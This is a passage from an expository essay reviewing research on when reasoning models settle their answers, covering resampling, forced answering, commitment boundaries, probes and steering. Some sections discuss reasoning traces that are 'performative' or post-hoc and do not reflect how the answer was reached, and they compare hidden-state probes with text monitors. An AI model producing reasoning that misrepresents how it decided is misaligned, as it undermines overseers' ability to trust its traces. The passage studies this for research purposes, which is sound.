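where a runs over the possible answers. If the model gets the right answer 80% of the time after the sentence and 40% of the time after a replacement, and all wrong answers count as one, then D = 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0.

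Sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work scored higher for influence on average than calculations and recalled facts, although calculations made up about a third of all sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the influential sentences thought anchors. Their explanation is that once the model has adopted a plan, the calculations mostly follow from it.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the binary form of the first 6 begins with a zero that does not count. The chance of a correct answer declined from the sixth sentence of its reasoning to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. The model then calculated that the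 number is 419,430 and needs 19 binary digits, identified the conflict with its earlier 20, and eventually found the leading zero.

When the probability rose, the model had not yet calculated 19. If researchers make it answer immediately after the thirteenth sentence, it still gets the problem wrong. That sentence made the correct answer likely by starting a calculation that would produce it. Similarly, deciding to check a sum with a calculator makes a correct total likely before the person knows what it is.

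The result comes mainly from one model and 20 traces, on problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain. On an easy problem, the curve would start near 1 and no sentence could raise it much.

### Whether reasoning makes the choice more consistent

Cui and Yu's tests could not show whether a trace makes a model's answers more or less random. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this. They presented models with 285 everyday emergencies in which a robot or a person must choose what to deal with first. In one, a healthy dog is standing in shallow water and an e-book reader has just fallen in. Each model answered each prompt four times in separate conversations.

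They measure consistency as the share of prompts on which no two of the four samples choose different actions. They ignore answers that choose neither action, so a prompt with one clear choice and three non-answers counts as consistent. If every sample chooses an action, the chance that all four agree is p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴, where p is the probability of one of the two actions. This is 16% for the kettle shop's probability of 0.61 and 81% for a probability of 0.95. A high score therefore means that the outcome probability is already close to 0 or 1 when the model has seen only the prompt.

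Thinking raised consistency from 31.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, from 29.8% to 61.4% for dots3-note-prev, and from 24.9% to 83.9% for MiniMax M3. The random sampling in the reasoning trace evidently did not scatter these models' choices. Claude Sonnet 5's consistency fell slightly, from 88.4% with reduced thinking to 85.3% at its default setting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.3% both without thinking and at its maximum thinking setting.

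GPT-5.6 Sol was about equally consistent without thinking and with maximum thinking, but it often favoured different actions in the two conditions. It put the person or animal first in 31.1% of responses without thinking and in only 2.5% with maximum thinking.

The effect also depends on the situation. Li and colleagues selected eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first, and asked about the risk to each side before asking for a choice. In these scenes, more thinking reduced consistency for three of the eight models with adjustable settings. Each score is based on only 16 combinations of scene and question order, so one combination changes it by more than six points.

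### When a small change of wording reverses the outcome

The refusal experiments raise an objection to saying that models make decisions at all. If two openings that mean nearly the same thing lead to opposite outcomes, it is hard to see what reason the model could have had for either. A random choice of words seems to have determined the outcome, and the rest of the trace followed from it.

Such forks can be as small as a single token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven kinds of task. GPT-3.5 is not a reasoning model, but it wrote out its steps before answering. At each position in an answer, they substituted each likely alternative token, sampled continuations, and tested statistically for abrupt changes in the outcome. In one trivia question, the correct answer remained the most likely until the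 34th token, after which nearly all the probability moved to a wrong one. Some forks were at punctuation marks or spaces.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forks might mean that models do not plan their answers and are "effectively deciding what the outcome will be as each new token is sampled". The existence of forks is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If an outcome is open at the start, with probability p₀, the squared changes in that probability must add up to p₀(1 − p₀) on average, and they can only occur at tokens. A comma may also be the first visible difference between two sentences that the network could have written, one about the defect and one about the deadline, so that sampling that one token selects between two lines of thought.

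The reasoning that follows a fork matters more than the size of the fork. Suppose one kettle trace opens with "The kettle is faulty" and another with "The customer says the kettle is faulty". The first opening leads the model to consider what the policy allows for defects and grant the refund on that basis. The second leads it to ask for proof, find none, and refuse. Each answer may then depend on a reason in its own trace. What remained of the rollback argument still applies, since nothing in the shared prompt explains why the two runs ended differently. But that is true of any two runs with the same prompt and different outcomes, whether they diverged at a comma or after a page of argument.

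The model's reasoning also branches on the binary-digits problem. In some runs, it converted the number to decimal and found a mistake that it missed in other runs. It may have tried the conversion by chance, but it reached the correct answer because the calculation exposed the mistake.

It is more troubling when the opening determines the outcome and the reasoning in between has no effect. This could easily happen in a model that learned by imitation. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 tends to use one style of opening when it is about to refuse, because it has already detected a problem with the request. A smaller model trained on its traces could learn that this opening goes with refusal without learning which requests should be refused. It would then sometimes produce the opening at random and refuse because of it. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly suggest that imitation may produce reasoning with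 the form of deliberation but not its full function.

For some requests, the Llama model's average over many runs is near the middle because it combines openings that almost always lead to compliance with openings that almost always lead to refusal. In these runs, the outcome is mostly settled after the first sentence. This is unlike a person wavering over a borderline case, for whom the considerations on each side have roughly equal pull.

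Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the opening while keeping the request the same. To test whether a model's reasons still matter after such an opening, an experiment could keep the opening and change the request, for instance by making it plainly harmless. If the model still refused, the opening alone would be responsible. If it complied, the request would still be affecting the choice, and the opening would have decided the earlier outcome only because the case was close.

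## What stopping the reasoning early shows

Resampling shows when the final answer becomes predictable, but not whether the model could already give it. To find that out, researchers use forced answering: they cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, credit Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) with inspiring their version, which works as follows:

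1. Let the model write a complete trace, and split it into sentences.
2. Keep the first k sentences and discard the rest.
3. Add the end-of-reasoning token and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Record what the model writes next.

Repeating this for every k gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any trace.

Forced answering can insert the end-of-reasoning token in the middle of a calculation, where the model is unlikely to produce it. It therefore measures what the model would answer if its reasoning were cut off from outside at that point.

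The method is most dependable when the trace already contains an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, selected traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that repeat the correct answer more than six times. They cut the traces just after the model had written a possible answer, and got the same answer back in more than 99.5% of cases. If a trace is cut earlier, the model has to produce an answer from unfinished work.

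### Answering now and answering later

Let pₖ be the outcome probability after sentence k, as before, and let qₖ be the probability of "yes" if the model has to answer at that point. Once the trace is complete, answering now and answering at the end are the same thing, so qₙ = pₙ. The outcome probability is the average of its possible later values, so

pₖ − qₖ = E[pₙ | first k sentences] − qₖ = E[qₙ − qₖ | first k sentences]

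The gap between the two probabilities is therefore the change the rest of the trace is expected to make to the forced answer's probability. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) derive this result for the probability of a correct answer in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They imagine two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the model had to answer now, it would be right 75% of the time in the first trace and 25% in the second. Stopping would help in the first trace and hurt in the second, but resampling gives 50% for both.

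The forced answer can be expected to improve as the model reasons, unlike the outcome probability. In a long series of cup shuffles, for example, it starts as a guess and gets better as the model writes down more positions. Zhou and colleagues call the forced-answer probability the model's "commitment", although a model made to answer early may still change its answer if it continues reasoning.

### How often the forced answer changes

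Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence in reasoning traces from several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. On average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The researchers conclude that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing.

These averages combine very different tasks. The table shows the share of Qwen3-4B's traces in which the forced answer changed at least once, before and after smoothing. Smoothing ignores changes that the model soon reverses.

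| Task | Answer changed (%) | After smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4 | 33.0 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5 | 37.0 |
| Selecting a tool | 2.3 | 1.2 |

In mathematics, most traces change the answer. Almost none do in tool selection, which is the closest of the four tasks to the kettle case because the model chooses an action. But the right tool may have been obvious in most of these queries, so the result is weak evidence about close calls. The 760-token figure is also less reliable than it looks. It is close to a plain average of the four tasks' figures, and the figure for tool selection apparently comes from about a dozen of 1,000 traces, because the answer never changed in the others.

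The paper's title claims more than forced answering can measure. The method identifies text that comes after the last change of answer, but that text could be an explanation, a check or a second attempt at the problem.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also measured how confident the forced answer is. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Their step confidence cₖ is the probability of the most likely first token when the model has to answer after sentence k. (An appendix describes it instead as the probability of the final answer's first token, which amounts to the same thing once the forced answer matches the final one.) The commitment boundary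 is the sentence with the largest gain:

k* = the k that maximises cₖ − cₖ₋₁

If the confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.25, 0.30, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 after five successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises the confidence by 0.55.

On average, the boundary was closer to the middle of the trace than to its end. In Gemma 4 it came after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and in GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. In some traces, the model gave confident forced answers before the boundary and later abandoned them. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final values. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", a philosophical term for a by-product that has no effects of its own.

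Every trace has a largest gain, so finding a boundary does not show that confidence jumped there. If confidence went from 0.20 to 0.34, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the boundary would be the second sentence, with a gain of 0.16, even though the other gains are almost as large. Evidence for a real jump comes from how much the largest gain exceeds the others. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

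The selection of traces also matters. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore rose by at least 0.5 in every remaining trace, which makes a large jump more likely. The finding that text before the boundary matters also follows partly from this selection. For example, they would have dropped a kettle trace that starts and ends with a confident "yes".

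To test the two sides of the boundary separately, they changed some numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 in either direction, then forced an answer. In one condition, they cut the trace off at the boundary and changed numbers in what remained. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same.

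| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the model has intact text to use only when the altered numbers come after the boundary. In that case, it can still read the text before the boundary, which was enough to produce the answer. A fairer test would alter the early text but leave the later text in place. The model might then recover the answer from the later text, which often repeats it.

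Even with the intact text available, 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the word "epiphenomenal", since something without effects could not change the answer. The result shows that the model reads the later text when it answers, but not that the later reasoning is useful, because the model may have copied an altered statement of the answer. Scalena and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that this text has no function, since they measured only its effect on forced answers.

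### Checks that could have failed

Suppose a kettle trace has reached the point where the model would answer "yes" if stopped. The model then rereads the policy to make sure it covers defects. It does, so the forced answer stays the same, and the check falls after the boundary. The check still mattered, because it would have changed the answer to "no" if the policy had excluded kettles.

The strength of this objection depends on how often checks catch errors. Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces per model. They used another model to find every possible answer in each trace, and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the later stretches of reasoning confirmed the existing answer, whether right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took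 up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A low rate of corrections can mean that the checks are weak or that there was little to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4% on MATH-500 and from 70.8% to 65.0% on the harder AIME 2025. Continuing past the first answer therefore removed more than half of the errors on MATH-500 and about a sixth on AIME 2025. These shares may be too high, because the program that detected first answers could have stopped some traces at an intermediate result, before the first answer.

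Other figures suggest that the checks are often weak. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on traces containing such checks. After a wrong answer, the models' next answer was right only about 4–6% of the time. Training on more examples of successful corrections did not raise this rate. Many of the wrong answers were probably on problems that the models could not solve at all, so more checking would not have helped.

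Counting only the checks that follow a complete answer also misses most of the checking. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports 19.1 checks per trace on intermediate steps and 6.1 on the finished answer. When the model replaced an intermediate step after checking it, the new version was more likely to be correct and more likely to contribute to the correct final answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) finds that 85–95% of rechecks of intermediate results confirm what the model had written. The other 5–15% correct something, a larger share than Kang and colleagues found for complete answers.

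The most direct way to test whether a model's checking can detect an error is to insert one. Zhou and colleagues did this with a small reasoning model, R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B, at 90 points where it would have answered a mathematics problem correctly if stopped. They inserted a false correction, in which the model appears to notice a mistake and replaces the right answer with a wrong one. When they forced an answer immediately, it was correct in 32.2% of cases and matched the inserted wrong answer in 64.4%. When they let the model continue, its final answer was correct in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

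The later reasoning had a large effect in this experiment because it repaired most of the damage. In an undisturbed trace there would be nothing to repair, so the forced answer would stay the same and the later reasoning would appear to have no effect. The result also bears on one of the five tests for a decision, whether the outcome resists disturbance. The outcome clearly did, but the model may have solved the problem again rather than held on to its earlier answer. A planted reversal in the kettle case would test commitment better, because that case has no single correct answer for the model to return to.

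Further reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues took 379 places in the reasoning where the 1.5B model would have answered correctly and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 of these places all four continuations kept the correct answer. Most of the losses came from a few problems. Using the correct answers to stop each trace at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a 7B version.

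### Answers the model can reach but not yet give

Forced answering can also make an answer look less settled than it is. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared forced answering with free continuation on mathematics, science and programming problems. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models, each with and without its thinking mode. At every tenth of a trace, they generated eight free continuations and counted the answer as recoverable once at least six were correct (seven with thinking mode off). By this measure, 52–88% of the tokens came after the answer was recoverable.

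Forcing the model to answer early often failed where letting it continue succeeded. After the first tenth of the trace, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode could still recover the answer by continuing on 70% of the MATH-500 problems, but its forced answer was correct on only 34%. Forcing failed and continuing succeeded on 208 problems, which is 42% of all 500, the figure in the paper's abstract, and about 59% of the recoverable ones.

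In one problem, the model had to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got this right, but the forced answer was 50. In another, with f(x) = 2ˣ, it had to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. All eight continuations reached it, but the forced answer was 4, an intermediate result.

Intermediate results may also explain some of the confident early answers in the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied. They interpret these answers as hypotheses that the model considered and then revised, and they report that separate traces of the same problem often share them. This overlap fits both explanations, because intermediate results such as the 4 and the 16 in a correct calculation could also recur across traces.

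The wording used to demand an answer also affects accuracy. On a sample of 100 problems, Qwen3-32B's forced answers after the first tenth of the trace were correct between 5% and 41% of the time, depending on which of five endings was used. For GPT-OSS-120B, the range was 0% to 26%. A wrong forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the network has not computed the right one.

Wang and Zhu go further and conclude that models know the answer before they can say it. They support this with an inequality,

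P(correct | continue) − P(correct | forced) ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two conditions in the probability of any event. The inequality holds because a correct answer is one such event. It shows that a large gap requires the added words to change the model's output a great deal, but it leaves open whether the answer was already in the hidden states.

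Wang and Zhu's other results suggest that the first tenth of the reasoning often did not settle the answer. Continuations from that point were about as long as the rest of the original trace (2,276 tokens compared with 2,163), so the model had room to do all the remaining work. The first tenth also contributed little. On the solvable MATH-500 problems, the continuations were correct 89.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% when the model started from scratch eight times and took the most common answer. Replacing 30% of the tokens in the first tenth with random ones lowered the success rate by only 2.8 points. This may be because the model could solve the problems without that text, which is a simpler explanation than Wang and Zhu's view that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state.

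A test on 50 problems used more closely spaced cuts. When the model could continue reasoning from a cut, it succeeded about 90% of the time, from the first 2% of the trace onwards. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy rose from 32% at that point to 91% halfway through. We would expect this pattern if the model was very likely to solve a problem but was still working out the answer at the early cuts.

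### What "already decided" can mean

Researchers use "commitment" for different points in a trace. *Drop the Act* (2026) places it at the first point where a model would be correct if stopped and made to answer, and states that this does not show whether the written steps caused the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the forced answer to stay correct from that point on. On its arithmetic problems, models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, did worse when stopped partway through, and became consistently correct only near the end. The choice of definition can therefore move the supposed decision from the start of the trace to near its end.

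| Measure | What "already decided" means | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| First correct forced answer (*Drop the Act*) | The model can give the correct answer if stopped | It may give a different one a few sentences later |
| Last change of the forced answer (Datta and colleagues) | In this trace, stopping at any later point gives the same answer | Other continuations from this point may end differently |
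| Largest gain in confidence (Scalena and colleagues) | The biggest single rise has happened | Later text may still be able to overturn the answer |
| Most continuations are correct (Wang and Zhu) | The model will probably reach the answer | It may not have worked the answer out yet |

The last change and the largest gain can be identified only once the trace is complete. Suppose the model would answer "yes" to the kettle request without any trace. In some of the 61% of runs that end in a refund, the forced answer will be "yes" after every sentence, and the method would date the decision to before the first word. But 39% of runs from the same prompt end in a refusal, so the outcome was still open at the start, even though the model would have answered "yes" if stopped there.

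In mathematics, the order is often reversed, and the outcome is settled well before the model gives the correct answer when stopped. The claim that a model has already decided is strongest when nearly every continuation ends in the answer the model gives when stopped. This is true of most of the 379 points that Zhou and colleagues examined. Even at these points, the answer could depend on a later check that happens to pass. Only changing the facts or planting an error would reveal that dependence.

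## Reading a choice from hidden states before it is written

Forced answering shows what a model would write if someone stopped it. Researchers with access to the network can also examine the model's hidden states without interrupting it. If those states already indicate the final answer before the reasoning trace begins, the model may have chosen first and written its reasons afterwards.

Just before the trace begins, the hidden states are the same in every run of the kettle prompt, so they can't be used to predict which 61% of runs will end in a refund. They can only distinguish this request from others, such as one that the model nearly always refuses.

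### How probes and steering work

A typical probe multiplies each number in a hidden state x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Researchers train the probe on hidden states from many runs with known outcomes. They adjust the weights w and the constant b until the probe's probabilities match those outcomes as closely as possible, then test it on other runs. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the "no" runs from the average of the "yes" runs and scores a new hidden state by how closely it points in the resulting direction.

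Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" run higher than a random "no" run, with ties counting as half. If three refunds score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two refusals score 0.6 and 0.2, the refund scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. If a model stays silent 87% of the time, a probe that always predicts silence is 87% accurate, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

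Since a probe can also read information that the model never uses, researchers test for an effect by steering, which adds a vector v to the hidden states while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

If v is the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state, a positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". Researchers can also copy in a whole hidden state from another run, as Kudo and colleagues did with arithmetic problems.

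### Rhymes planned before the line

The best-known evidence that a model can hold a choice before writing it comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers found a pattern for "rabbit" in the hidden states at the line break, before the model had started the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

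When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also inserted patterns for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems. The next line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time, and the words before it changed too. These patterns resemble the intentions that Bratman described.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a hidden state as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and the earlier text that prepares for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a".

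By this standard, many models plan their rhymes only partly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used steering to replace the planned rhyme in Qwen3 models. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the line ended in the new rhyme. But when the researchers kept the words before the rhyme and let the model finish the line without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. In those cases, the steering had changed the last word without fitting the earlier words to it.

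In couplets, a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of lines switched to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the probes had also worked. Replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line did change the ending in those two models, so they apparently get the rhyme from that position when they generate the rhyming word.

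According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* (2026) used steering and found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters also rely on that last word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no such effect at the line break in much smaller models. Some models can therefore hold a choice of word before writing it, but a probe alone doesn't show which ones do.

### Tool calls predicted before the trace

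The models in the rhyme experiments were choosing words, and they wrote no reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a choice of action by two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of available tools, and the model either called one or did not. The prompts came from When2Call and from a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

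The researchers trained probes on the hidden state just before the first token of the trace. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dropped at around the 5% point of the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes at the start and end of the trace predicted the same action more than 80% of the time.

The early drop could mean that the model becomes unsure, or it could result from where the hidden states are read. The position before the trace comes at the same point in every prompt's format, whereas the position 5% of the way through the trace may fall on any word. The hidden state there may mostly help produce the next word, with the information about the tool call stored at other positions.

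The researchers then steered the models using the difference between their average hidden states when they called a tool and when they did not. They tested 100 new examples in each direction. The following percentages of choices flipped with reasoning on and the strongest steering.

| Model and prompts | Tool calls prevented (%) | Tool calls induced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
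| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

(The abstract gives the range as 7–79%, and a second table implies 45% rather than 49% for the first entry.) In one example, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play songs, but with steering it argued in its trace for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

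A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the effect was not due to general disruption. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues added the steering vector while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote afterwards, so it also affected the reasoning and the answer directly. The experiment shows that this direction in the hidden states can influence tool calls, but not that the state before the trace had already determined them.

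One of the paper's comparisons suggests that steering during the trace mattered. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 62% of Qwen3-4B's examples with reasoning and in only 29% without it. If the choice were complete before the trace, this difference would be hard to explain. A simple explanation is that the vector acted on hundreds more tokens when there was a trace, and each could move the text further towards the call.

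### Easy questions and difficult ones

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks that depend on reasoning to different degrees. These are not reasoning models, but the prompt asked them to think step by step and gave four worked examples. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

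Cox and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the reasoning. For questions the models had answered correctly, they also replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a misleading argument. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by removing reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
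|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7 | 68 |
| Social judgements | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1 | 18 |
| Sports | 0.910 | 9.4 | 24 | 36 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 | 6 | 32 |

The answer was hardest to read in logical deduction, where the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 and reasoning raised accuracy most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers while they write. But reasoning helped almost as much with sports, where the AUROC was much higher. Removing the reasoning also changed few of the correct answers in logical deduction, so the models could apparently often reach those answers without it, even though a simple probe had trouble finding them beforehand.

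The anachronisms row is the most relevant to whether the models had already decided. The probe could read the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet a misleading argument reversed that answer about two-thirds of the time.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering in a random perpendicular direction. Cox and colleagues note that they also steered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, which may have partly biased the choice of the final token. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

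Difficulty had a similar effect on much larger reasoning models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond often take several steps. Probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that combines the hidden states of earlier tokens using learned weights.

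They compared this probe with a text monitor, a separate language model that read the trace so far and named the answer the trace pointed to, if any. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the beginning, and the monitor matched it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rises over the trace. If the probe's accuracy goes from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 20% to 100%, their slopes are 0.2 and 0.8 per trace, a difference of 0.6. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was smaller.

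The researchers call the early part of an easy trace "performative" because the model writes as if it were still working on an answer that it already has. But they told the monitor to give no answer unless the trace supported one, so that it would not use its own knowledge. A well-informed person who saw only the question could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer too, because DeepSeek-R1 usually gets easy questions right.

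Some traces were also less settled than they looked. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Steps in which the model reconsidered or backtracked were about twice as common in the remaining traces. In one trace about printing in Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 reached 90%. After the difference between the versions came up in the trace, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

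### Choices that become readable late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a choice that depends more on judgement. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak, for example to correct a factual error, or stay silent. Before the reasoning trace, a probe on the hidden states predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the hidden states added almost nothing beyond the text. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three quarters of the way through the trace, and rose to 0.976 at the end.

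Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. Its choice could be predicted from the hidden states at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone. The method can therefore detect an early choice when there is one, which makes its failure to find one in the reasoning version more informative.

Mendi and Bent also trained probes to identify the kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. Before the trace began, these probes were right about half the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five kinds. By the end of the trace, they were right only about a third of the time. The model apparently encoded the kind of situation at the start and determined its response later.

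The result comes from 196 examples and four positions in the trace. In complete conversations, as opposed to short reconstructed ones, the hidden states did contain some information early on that was not in the text. By the end, the trace may state the choice in words, which makes the high score there less impressive.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines this last problem. When a model is about to write "refund", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that word, even if the sentence goes on to reject a refund. A probe that appears to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting its next word.

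To separate the two, they used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, and found places where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong candidate. The prompt asked for an explanation, but the model's thinking mode was off. At these places, one probe identified the next candidate mentioned 96.6% of the time. A second probe identified the final answer there only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar difference. The probe's accuracy for the final answer rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model stated it to 85.7% one token before.

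Han and colleagues also replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The model then mentioned the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. They treat this result as exploratory. Their planned steering test failed its check because steering at the answer changed none of 400 answers, so they draw no causal conclusion from that test.

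They also report a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with thinking on, a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* predicted the final answer with accuracy 63 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 23 points above for the next option mentioned. Even before the trace had referred to any option, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline. When the model was wrong, the probe usually predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one, so in this setting it was tracking the model's eventual choice.

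Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and probe type between these experiments, so they cannot tell which change reversed the result. The reversal fits the difference between recall and computation in the other studies, but Han and colleagues' attempt to test the same models on both tasks failed because some probes did not train properly. Their warning applies mainly to positions within a trace, because just before the trace the model is about to write something like "The user wants", which does not name a candidate.

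### From readable to decided

To get from these probe results to an early decision, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Before the trace, a probe can predict the final answer from the hidden states.
2. The hidden states therefore contain the answer, and not just facts about the prompt that usually go with it.
3. The model produces its answer from what the probe detects.
4. The reasoning that follows would not change the answer.
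5. So the model decided before it reasoned.

The experiments support the first claim for easy questions and many tool calls, but successful prediction is weak evidence for the second. Suppose the shop's model always refunds kettles returned within 30 days and always refuses those returned after 60. If the test contains only such requests, a probe that has learned to read the number of days will have an AUROC of 1. The number of days alone would predict the outcome equally well, although it is not a decision. The hidden states may simply represent a request whose outcome the policy largely determines.

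This problem affects the tool-call experiments in particular. One of their two prompt sets mixed requests that suited the available tools with requests that did not, so a probe could predict the model's action by detecting whether the tool fitted the request. The main results, unlike Mendi and Bent's, include no text-only classifier, so they do not show how well the words alone would predict the action.

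Cox and colleagues accept a version of this point. They think that the probes detect concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", from which the answer follows in context, rather than a direction meaning "my answer is A". Detecting such a concept may be enough for a judgement, but it is not enough for an action. A network that represents an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima as impossible needs little more to judge that the sentence contains an anachronism. But recognising that a kettle is defective doesn't settle whether to refund it.

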